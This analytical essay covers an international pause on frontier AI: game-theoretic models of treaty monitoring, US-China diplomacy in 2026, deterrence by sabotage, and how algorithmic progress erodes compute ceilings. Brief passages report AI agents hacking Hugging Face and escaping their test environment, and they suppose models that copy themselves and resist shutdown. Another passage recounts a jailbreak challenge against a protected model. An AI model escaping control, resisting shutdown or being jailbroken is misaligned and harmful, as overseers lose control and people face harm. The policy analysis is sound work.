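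If China and the United States both stopped developing more capable AI, China would risk staying in second place. Under the MIRI draft, each country would keep the models it already had, and the Americans would have better ones and more chips to run them on. But China is also more likely to lose an open race, so a freeze may still be the best outcome it can expect. American trade policy makes this argument harder to believe. Three days before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably suspect that a ceiling on training had the same purpose as these restrictions.

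Most other states have no frontier laboratory to restrain. They fear that two powers will write the rules and keep the technology, and the MIRI draft does start with a council of only the United States and China. But they would also suffer from a disaster that somebody else caused, so they have a strong reason to want some agreement.

### How long could a pause hold?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models these interests. In the model, a leader and a follower agree to a 36-month pause when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Both stop making AI more capable, continue their safety research and pay for monitoring.

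Each country scores 1 for surviving and up to 4 more for its share of strategic control, which is half in an open race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. That gives each country:

- both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- it breaks out and the rival doesn't respond: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
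- it waits while the rival breaks out: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Without monitoring, each state scores higher by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and score 1.0. With monitoring, a rival that learns of a breakout in time can restart its own programme, which cuts the cheat's score from 3.2 to 1.0. Because a state scores 2.5 when both comply, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught is at least (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or 32 per cent.

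Inspectors have to detect cheating within the *response window*, the time in which a state can act after a breakout begins and before it becomes decisive. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. It needs the extra time because 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from picking up the leader's methods, and it has less to pick up as it gets closer.

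If inspectors make *m* findings a month on average, at random times, their chance of making at least one in *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). For a 32 per cent chance, *m* must be 0.383 ÷ *w*. Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

The trouble is that the window shrinks. Gan assumes that both countries' stocks of computing power double every six months, even during the pause. A secret programme that starts in month 24 therefore has 16 times as much hardware as one that starts on the first day. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so it does research only four times as fast at the same level of AI, but that is enough to cut the catch-up time by more than half:

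| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9. After that, inspections could still deter a breakout, but neither country would be willing to pay for them. The follower is still exactly as far behind as on the first day, so nothing visible has changed by then.

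Two changes would make the agreement last longer. If it also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this, the joint pause becomes safer. Gan illustrates this by lowering the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent. Cooperation is then worth more and cheating is less tempting, so the agreement holds to month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, it holds to month 31.8. The model stops applying at that point, but not because cooperation fails. Only about four months of the pause remain, so the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed.

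### Which assumptions carry the result

Gan chose the values for survival and control without evidence, as the paper says, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. Other plausible inputs change it a great deal:

| Change to the example | Agreement holds to |
|---|---|
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
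| The leader would win 60 per cent of control in an open race, instead of half | Month 2.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader, but is still six months behind | It never starts |

The last row suggests that waiting until China has caught up before negotiating would make an agreement harder to reach. A follower with as much computing power as the leader relies on its own research and needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so monitoring has to be much cheaper before an agreement can begin. In this model, chip export controls make an agreement easier to sustain, although they also make China less willing to trust the country proposing it.

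The catch-up time shrinks because computing power grows. If the parties froze their stocks of chips as well as their models, it would stay at 12 months. The MIRI draft would allow such a freeze, but Plan A would not impose one, so Gan's warning fully applies to Plan A.

A more doubtful assumption is that a follower wins something decisive by overtaking a leader that is standing still. In Gan's example, a follower that breaks out on the first day does overtake the leader, but a leader that waits out the full 36 months before restarting is still the first to reach AI better than the top human experts, in month 39.6. A breakout is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is enough, for example because the follower could use it to disable the leader's computers. If reaching that level of AI first is what counts, the follower has much less reason to cheat. The leader might still have a reason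 to cheat. Gan fixes the leader's window at 12 months in the main example, and in a version where that window also shrinks, the agreement holds only to month 12.4.

The model also assumes that every finding is true and public, so states never dispute an ambiguous power reading, as they could with real monitoring. It counts the resources that monitoring takes but not the secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a government that cheated anyway would still escape detection 68 per cent of the time. People who think one successful breakout could end humanity would want far more monitoring than that.

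The governments' beliefs about how dangerous AI is may matter more than any of these inputs. With Gan's other values unchanged, a country would no longer be tempted to break out if it believed that advancing alone carried more than a 34 per cent chance of catastrophe, because the score would then fall below 2.5. Governments that believed this would need inspectors mainly to reassure each other. Scher and colleagues hope for something similar, since they expect the political will to appear once leaders understand the risk.

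But fear can also weaken an agreement. In another version, Gan uses the much higher risks of the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. A leader that discovers a breakout would rather keep waiting than join that race. The follower knows this, so the leader's threat to restart doesn't deter it. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research has made a race more survivable, and the agreement holds from then until month 10.4.

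Even when monitoring is good enough, both countries racing remains a stable outcome in the model, because neither gains by stopping alone. Diplomats still have to persuade each government that the other will stop.

### The diplomacy of 2026

The laboratories asked for an international way to slow AI development before governments did much to create one. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, backed an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The same plan makes an automated AI researcher one of OpenAI's main goals, so the company wanted a way to slow development but did not intend to use it yet.

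Secretary-General Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI at the United Nations in September, according to Aguirre. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer.

President Trump had rejected any global scheme of this kind but was readier to deal with China directly. During Xi's state visit on 23–25 September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls the talks the "China-U.S.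 AI Dialogue". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the AI incident channel, or what either side would have to tell the other.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump also said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

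Bessent made the most specific claim in a television interview the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This covers far more than the 2024 Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Without a written text, China would find it hard to hold the United States to the promise.

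Britain has the most developed plan for a wider agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). His pitch was that Britain could act as an honest broker, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

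- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these is a ceiling or a trigger, although Burnham justified the compact by warning of AI that improves itself without human direction. A later limit would need incident reports and outside checks, which governments might accept even if they reject a limit. Britain is seeking this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

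Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

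Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. A dialogue and an incident channel are reasonable first steps of that kind, but neither country signed anything in 2026 that commits it to further steps.

### What members could offer

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known precedent for a bargain between states that have a technology and states that don't. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar bargain for AI, in which states that join would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

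AI is in one way easier to share than reactors, because copying a model costs almost nothing. But running it for a whole country takes many chips, and the same chips can train a new model. A country that received 10,000 H100s for its hospitals and schools could train a model up to the MIRI draft's ceiling in about three days. It would be much safer for members to run the models in monitored data centres and sell or give access over the internet. But recipients would then depend on a supplier that could cut them off in a dispute, and many already fear being excluded this way. Jointly managed regional centres with resident inspectors might be an acceptable compromise.

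Many countries that joined the nuclear bargain without weapons also regard its promise of disarmament as broken, because the nuclear powers still have theirs. An AI treaty would invite the same complaint from the start if it let American and Chinese companies keep their strongest private models while forbidding everyone else to build equally strong ones.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to encourage countries to join. Members agreed to stop trading those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out became more expensive as more countries joined. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for it. Eventually every UN member joined.

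An equivalent rule for AI would let members sell AI chips and chip-making machines only to other members. It could be very effective, because a handful of companies in the United States and allied countries control the supply. It would work less well on China, which already faces such restrictions. Bessent said China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence but was ordering few while it tried to build its own supply. He thought it was probably many years behind in that effort. An offer to lift the controls would therefore give China a real reason to join now, but that reason would weaken as Chinese chips improve.

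The ozone treaty also had an easier task, because manufacturers could develop substitutes for the chemicals and nobody hoped to dominate the world by using them. A government that believes superintelligence would bring it lasting supremacy won't forgo that for better terms of trade.

### Threats against violators

The sanctions in the MIRI draft would take years to hurt a large economy, while a breakout in Gan's example takes less than a year. They would therefore be useful mainly for deterring states that are still deciding whether to start one.

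In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a harsher kind of deterrence already exists, which they call *mutual assured AI malfunction* after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals can spy on the project, sabotage its training runs with covert cyberattacks, attack its data centres or power plants more openly and, if all that fails, bomb them. Since every state knows this, none should expect its bid to succeed. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres far from cities.

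The threat of sabotage could support an agreement by making punishment worse than a return to racing. Suppose that in Gan's example, sabotage reduced the score of a state caught cheating from 1.0 to 0. Inspectors would then need only a 22 per cent chance of catching a cheat, and the agreement would hold until about month 30 instead of month 18.9.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak on the most important question, which is when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but an AI project becomes threatening gradually, inside buildings that also serve ordinary customers. A rival that strikes early may start a war over a harmless system, and one that waits for proof may act too late. Sabotage may also delay a project by only a few weeks if the owner keeps copies of the model elsewhere. Each side would also have to decide whether an unexplained data centre failure was an accident or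 an attack, and the incident channel could sensibly be used for this.

Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power. A threat to do so is believable only if the state making it fears the AI project more than a war with that power. A threat to restart one's own AI programme is weaker but much more credible. To deter a great power from breaking a treaty, the other parties would probably have to rely on early detection and the prospect of a renewed race, with sabotage as an unspoken possibility.

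### States that refuse to sign

An agreement between only the United States and China would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues think that without global enforcement, the next closest developer would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. They expect nearly all other states to join once the two powers lead, both out of concern about the risk and because of the two powers' influence.

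States that depend on Washington or Beijing for trade or protection would plausibly join. A government that refused would lose its supply of new chips and could not build a secret factory to replace it. But it would keep the chips it already had, and no inspector would have the right to examine them. It could also attract researchers who disliked the ban and were willing to emigrate. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are able to contribute to frontier AI, so a few hundred of them could staff a serious project.

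Force is harder to justify legally against states that never joined the treaty than against members that violate it, because a treaty binds only the countries that agree to it. The UN Security Council could authorise action, but any of its five permanent members could veto it. Force may also backfire. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop it from producing material for a bomb, but the Security Council condemned the attack and Iraq began a larger and more secret weapons programme.

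Russia would be the most difficult country to leave out of the agreement. It has nuclear weapons, a permanent seat on the Security Council and long experience of sanctions, and in November it joined the United States in resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. It is well behind in frontier AI and short of advanced chips, so members could safely contain it for a time without fighting it. Containment would become less safe as dangerous AI came to need less hardware.

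### Is resilience a better aim?

Some critics think states should not want such an agreement even if they could get it. The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades, because businesses and public bodies are slow to reorganise around a new technology. On this view, there is time to deal with problems as they appear, and an agreement that holds AI back would give up better medicine, science and public services to protect against a danger that may never exist.

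They recommend *resilience* instead, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whoever causes it. Society can defend against AI-assisted hacking by finding and repairing software flaws faster, and against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and watching for outbreaks. These measures also work against attackers who use no AI, and they don't require anyone to verify what a rival is doing.

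Some of their objections to restricting AI itself are practical. As training gets cheaper, a restriction has to cover more people and needs more intrusive surveillance. It also leaves powerful AI to a few licensed companies or governments, so one mistake or abuse affects everyone, and it takes useful tools away from defenders.

Scher and colleagues agree that their treaty would have many of these drawbacks. They list forgone benefits, losses to industry and financial markets, and some risk of authoritarian abuse, and say that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology. But they argue that resilience will fail in at least one important case. Some technologies permanently favour the attacker, and biological weapons may be one of them. Even where defence is possible, it may come too late. It may be possible to secure every critical computer system eventually, but AI that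 can attack those systems is likely to arrive first. Superintelligence might also create kinds of weapon that nobody has thought to prepare for.

The argument about late defences is convincing, but by itself it supports a delay of some years, not a halt that could last decades. The case for the longer halt depends on loss of control. Seat belts and DNA screening work because people are better than the threat at planning ahead, which might not be true of an AI that could anticipate each defence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system will appear suddenly or escape ordinary controls. Recent events have weakened their doubt about escape more than their doubt about sudden appearance. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment, but people noticed, and the damage was limited.

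The benefits lost also depend on where the ceiling is set. The MIRI draft exempts existing models and narrow research, so adopting it would sacrifice much less than giving up AI. Some patients could still miss out on a treatment that only a better general model would have found.

Resilience and restraint can complement each other. Altman and Pachocki want the ability to slow development so that resilience, safety and alignment can keep pace. Burnham announced his compact alongside another £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence, after an attack on Britain's welfare ministry that he thought AI had probably assisted. States that joined an agreement would still need such defences, because a hidden site or a country outside the treaty could produce the kind of attack the agreement was meant to prevent.

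## How long would the limits hold, and when would they be lifted?

An agreement would weaken over time even if every state joined and obeyed it. It would limit the number of operations a developer may use, but *algorithmic progress* (better methods that reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability) would let developers achieve more with the same number. The parties would have to keep tightening the limits to hold AI at the same level, and eventually decide whether to lift them.

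### How a fixed limit loses force

If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *k* each year, then after *t* years it is:

- C(t) = C(0) ÷ kᵗ

Suppose C(0), the compute needed for a dangerous system today, is 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored has 16 H100s, which at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s per chip perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, a fiftieth of that amount. If the compute needed falls by a factor of k each year, a year's work on the cluster would be enough when kᵗ = 50, or after ln 50 ÷ ln k years. Barnett reports estimates of k ranging from 3 to 60, which give about 3.6 years and about one year respectively.

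| k | Time until the system fits under the 10²⁴ ceiling | Time until 16 H100s could train it in a year | Time until one H100 could train it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 5.6 years | 9.6 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 3.6 years | 6.1 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 1.7 years | 2.9 years |
| 20 | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 60 | 7 months | 1 year | 1.6 years |

At every rate, the system falls below the legal limit before an unmonitored cluster can train it. Inspectors could still refuse such a run, but they would first have to recognise the danger.

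The draft lets its technical body test legally trained models to learn what a given number of operations can now achieve, and then lower the thresholds. There isn't much room to lower them. At k = 10, a ceiling that kept pace would fall in two years from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, the level below which the draft currently requires no permission. The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to about five after one year at k = 3, or to fewer than two at k = 10. MIRI already doubts that inspectors could enforce a limit of 16.

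Starting with a lower ceiling helps less than one might expect. Each tenfold cut makes the limit hold about two years longer at k = 3, one year longer at k = 10 and seven months longer at k = 60. The thousandfold gap between the lowest and highest proposed ceilings equals about six years of progress at k = 3 and 20 months at k = 60.

### Where 3 and 60 come from

The lower figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who used data from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training. The higher one comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by Scher (2025), who co-wrote the draft treaty. He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten tests. For each score, he picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and measured how steeply that compute fell. The weighted average was a 57-fold fall each year,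 which he rounds to 60, and the median was 16-fold.

Scher's figure includes gains from post-training, such as the training that produces reasoning models. Those models do well partly because they use more inference, which he doesn't count. He also measures *catch-up*, or how soon someone can match a level another developer has already reached. Followers know the goal is attainable, and they can train a small model on a large one's answers, a technique called *distillation*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example in which a distilled model kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the computing.

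The 60-fold figure is also noisy, since the rates at different scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold. In the discussion under Scher's post, a critic argued that the figure was inflated by two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for poor methods with huge amounts of computing. Scher reran the analysis without them and got an average of 44-fold and the same median, and the critic withdrew the point. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. But when the two forecast how much less computing would be needed to match one DeepSeek model a year later, Scher's central guess was 20-fold and the critic's was about 13-fold.

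Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI puts k at around 10, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between 2 and 50, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. All these estimates came before OpenAI published its loss scores. The recent acceleration in those scores doesn't show that k has risen. In METR's analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted loss against release date, which doesn't separate better methods from larger training runs.

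For a treaty, 60 is probably too pessimistic. It describes how quickly a small developer can match a model that someone else already has, and the MIRI draft lets people use existing models. The treaty is meant to prevent systems that nobody has built, so a violator would have no such model to copy. As Epoch AI points out, distillation makes a known level of ability easier to reach but doesn't make a higher one possible. A figure between 3 and 10 therefore seems more sensible for planning, unless a laboratory trains a dangerous model just before the treaty takes effect and the model's outputs leak.

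### Would a ceiling slow its own erosion?

The rate of algorithmic progress may depend on how much computing power developers use. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe, because the two models' algorithms don't look that different.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older type of network it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend continues to 10²³ FLOP, the total efficiency gain exceeds 20,000-fold. Much of what looks like a stream of inventions may therefore come from two, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, whose benefits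 grew as developers built bigger models.

If this is right, a ceiling would slow algorithmic progress by stopping the growth in scale, and a small hidden cluster would gain least from known methods. Both effects would greatly help a treaty. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result at 10²³ is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude, and the study leaves out post-training. Epoch AI thinks better data explains most of the gains, and notes that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. Developers can keep improving their data under a ceiling.

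### Which losses could governments reverse?

Algorithmic progress is one of 15 developments that Barnett thinks could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. He grades each by how easily they could reverse it. The table groups the main ones:

| What goes wrong | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Owners learn to fool the monitoring of their chips | Yes |
| AI companies become influential enough to block limits | Yes |
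| States refuse inspections, or nobody punishes violations | Yes |
| AI chips spread too widely to track | With difficulty |
| Developers learn to train large models across many small sites | With difficulty |
| Restrictions on research fail | With difficulty |
| Society comes to depend on AI that keeps improving | With difficulty |
| Better algorithms make small clusters sufficient | Almost impossible |
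| Longer inference or a new approach removes the need for large training runs | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |

The changes Barnett considers reversible are mostly political. A government that refuses inspectors this year may accept them after a serious scare, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded or make researchers forget a method.

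Chips fall in between, because police and inspectors can seize them once they find them. Smuggled chips leave few sales records. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Governments could make matters worse by stockpiling chips before a treaty takes effect. Barnett suggests that governments discourage sales to small buyers now and encourage those buyers to rent computing from large data centres.

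A cheater could train a model across many small sites by combining clusters that are each too small to monitor. One group has already pre-trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. States could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for the traffic that such training produces, though a skilled operator might disguise that traffic.

Longer inference is a different problem, because it makes a model more capable after the training run that inspectors approved. It may be less serious than its grade suggests, because a model that is dangerous only when it uses a great deal of inference will need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching.

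The release of a dangerous model would be the hardest to deal with, since a few chips are enough to run it. If the model could also copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown, governments would have very poor options. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet. He doubts even these would be enough, because some data centres have shielding.

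Barnett's table has no separate row for AI that automates research, but his definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes it. He says such AI would also make restrictions on human researchers far less effective.

Barnett adds that governments should act early because nobody can tell where the points of no return are. The same argument could be made in any year, so it doesn't help a government judge whether 2028 would be too late. It does support steps that cost little and keep a later limit possible, such as tracking AI chips.

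### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues propose to slow the erosion of the limits by restricting research, which they admit is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue for it because AI improves through both more computing and better algorithms, so under a treaty that limits only one, AI could still advance through the other. They also worry about sudden jumps. The transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. An approach to AI unlike today's might need so little computing that a ceiling on training would not stop it.

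Their draft restricts:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- methods for training outside monitored sites or evading the thresholds
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The treaty's technical body would classify each kind of restricted research as controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring, or prohibited. States would have to stop anyone from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular applications would stay unrestricted, provided it doesn't advance general abilities.

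If Epoch AI is right that better data has driven most of the progress, the boundary will be hard to police. Companies improve their data by filtering it, buying it from specialists and having models write more of it. Much of this looks like routine commercial work, and no journal publishes it. The draft's wording seems broad enough to cover this work, and inspectors can examine the data for any declared run, but not the data used on a small unmonitored cluster.

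Each state would have an agency that stays in contact with people working near the restricted research areas and penalises violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. An unlisted technique in an approved training run would also be evidence that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

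Interviewing the researchers who matter most is feasible only because there are so few of them. Scher and colleagues counted a total of 2,708 contributors named in the papers and announcements for six leading models. They estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred are critical. The head of one Amazon laboratory said that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. If a team could conduct 200 interviews a year, 50 teams could question all 5,000 researchers twice a year. Covering the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences would require 700 teams, and the millions with basic technical knowledge would be too many to interview.

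Secret recruitment is also easier to notice in a small field. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb. Intelligence agencies could similarly watch for well-known AI researchers who disappear from public view.

To prevent misconduct, the draft allows the researcher's own government to oversee the interviews. This is a weakness, because someone who works on that government's secret programme is very unlikely to describe it with an official in the room. The whistleblower provisions are more useful here. Scher and colleagues would set up confidential reporting channels, void any contract terms that restrict reports, and have other states offer asylum to informants and their families. They also considered paying informants, but thought that governments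 might see this as bribing their citizens to betray them.

Even so, they accept that a few researchers with ordinary computers could probably pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed. The treaty would drive such work underground and deprive it of money, colleagues and large experiments, which should slow it considerably. The longer the halt must last, the more the work would have to slow. To keep the 10²⁵ FLOP system beyond the reach of 16 H100s for 20 years, the restrictions would have to reduce k to about 1.2.

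### Scientific freedom and authoritarian misuse

A ban on teaching and publishing would go much further than most democracies allow in peacetime. The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

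Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But they were postponing a few experiments in a new field, while the AI draft would end many people's careers, and most of the relevant knowledge is already in textbooks and private companies. Scher and colleagues suggest learning from a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Paying AI researchers in a similar way would probably do more to secure cooperation than the penalties.

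The more serious objection is that the treaty would help authoritarian governments. It would gather AI hardware in places the state can watch, have officials monitor training runs, and give governments a reason to track scientists. Scher and colleagues concede that rulers could abuse these measures, but reply that the alternative is worse, because on the present course a private company will probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people might control it. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts nuclear research. They also argue that international control, narrow powers and openness would limit abuse.

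The comparison is persuasive to people who expect superintelligence soon and think its owners could control it, but those who accept neither premise see only the new police powers. The proposed safeguards would be weakest in countries that already imprison critics, where people need them most. Such a government could call an inconvenient researcher's work "restricted" and cite a treaty in its defence. The technical body could publish its definitions and hear appeals from researchers, but it could not protect them from their own police.

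### When AI does the research

Interviews and offers of asylum can expose a secret project only through people who know about it, and a project that used AI agents would need fewer people. Scher and colleagues therefore want the halt to begin before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. Kaplan, of Anthropic, sets the weaker condition of avoiding AI that improves itself without human oversight.

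There may be little time to stop before models cross the line. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest assessment of public models, found that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A treaty body might therefore not know whether the models it allows people to keep have crossed that line.

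Whether automated research would overwhelm a ceiling depends on how much research effort improves training efficiency. Suppose training becomes 2ʳ times as efficient each time cumulative research doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates by itself because each gain lets AI researchers produce the next one sooner. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows. Epoch AI reports that estimates of r fall both above and below 1. Accounting for faster recent progress would raise these estimates, while accounting for gains that appear only in large training runs would lower them.

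Epoch AI's essay argues that a runaway is, on balance, less likely than its author once thought, because AI researchers would still need large experiments. But it gives about a 15 per cent chance that automated research would bring a 100,000-fold gain in training efficiency in a year. A system that needs 10²⁵ FLOP to train would then need 10²⁰, so someone could train it on a single H100 in about three days, and no inspectorate could prevent them.

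If large experiments turn out to be essential, controlling chips would still slow an automated research programme, even though controlling people no longer would. The treaty would then depend almost entirely on finding hidden chips and checking how declared chips are used, which Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

### Writing the exit

Because the limits would erode, the parties have reason to use the time well, and they need to agree on what that means. Scher and colleagues give their treaty unlimited duration. They suggest lifting it when *alignment*, the field that tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend, has a record of success over several years and experts agree that its methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored development project. They leave the details open.

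Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines the problem in more depth. The paper surveys eight sets of arms control and environmental treaties and finds that none states what achievement would end it. They mostly specify how a dissatisfied member can leave. Finke then grades possible conditions on how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily the parties could verify them, how much freedom they leave to states, and how well they have worked before:

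| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom for states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the limits | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
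| Leave the condition to be specified later | – | – | High | Medium |

A fixed term is the easiest to agree on, but the limits would end on the set date whether or not AI had become safer. Companies could spend the last year preparing to race afterward.

The absence of incidents seems to be a weaker criterion for lifting the limits. Finke accepts that quiet years with limited AI are little evidence of what would happen without limits, and that someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause an incident on purpose. It may also be unclear whether an AI system or its user was at fault. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors.

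Progress in *preparedness*, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope, is the only condition that scores high on accuracy, but it is hard to decide who would judge it. A council of experts could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, but governments might care more about unemployment, or be more willing to take risks than the council. Governments could instead give the council a list of problems to be solved, such as proving mathematically that an AI system will stay within set rules, though many AI developers think such proofs are out of reach.

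Practical tests are easier to run, but a good result may not last. Finke describes one in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten harmful questions, and none got it to answer all ten. The developer then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded within five days.

Finke recommends that the treaty create an organisation to write the condition for lifting the limits, because nobody can yet write a satisfactory one. Any condition would have to deal with AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The agreement would run for five years. If the parties could not accept the organisation's proposals by then, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

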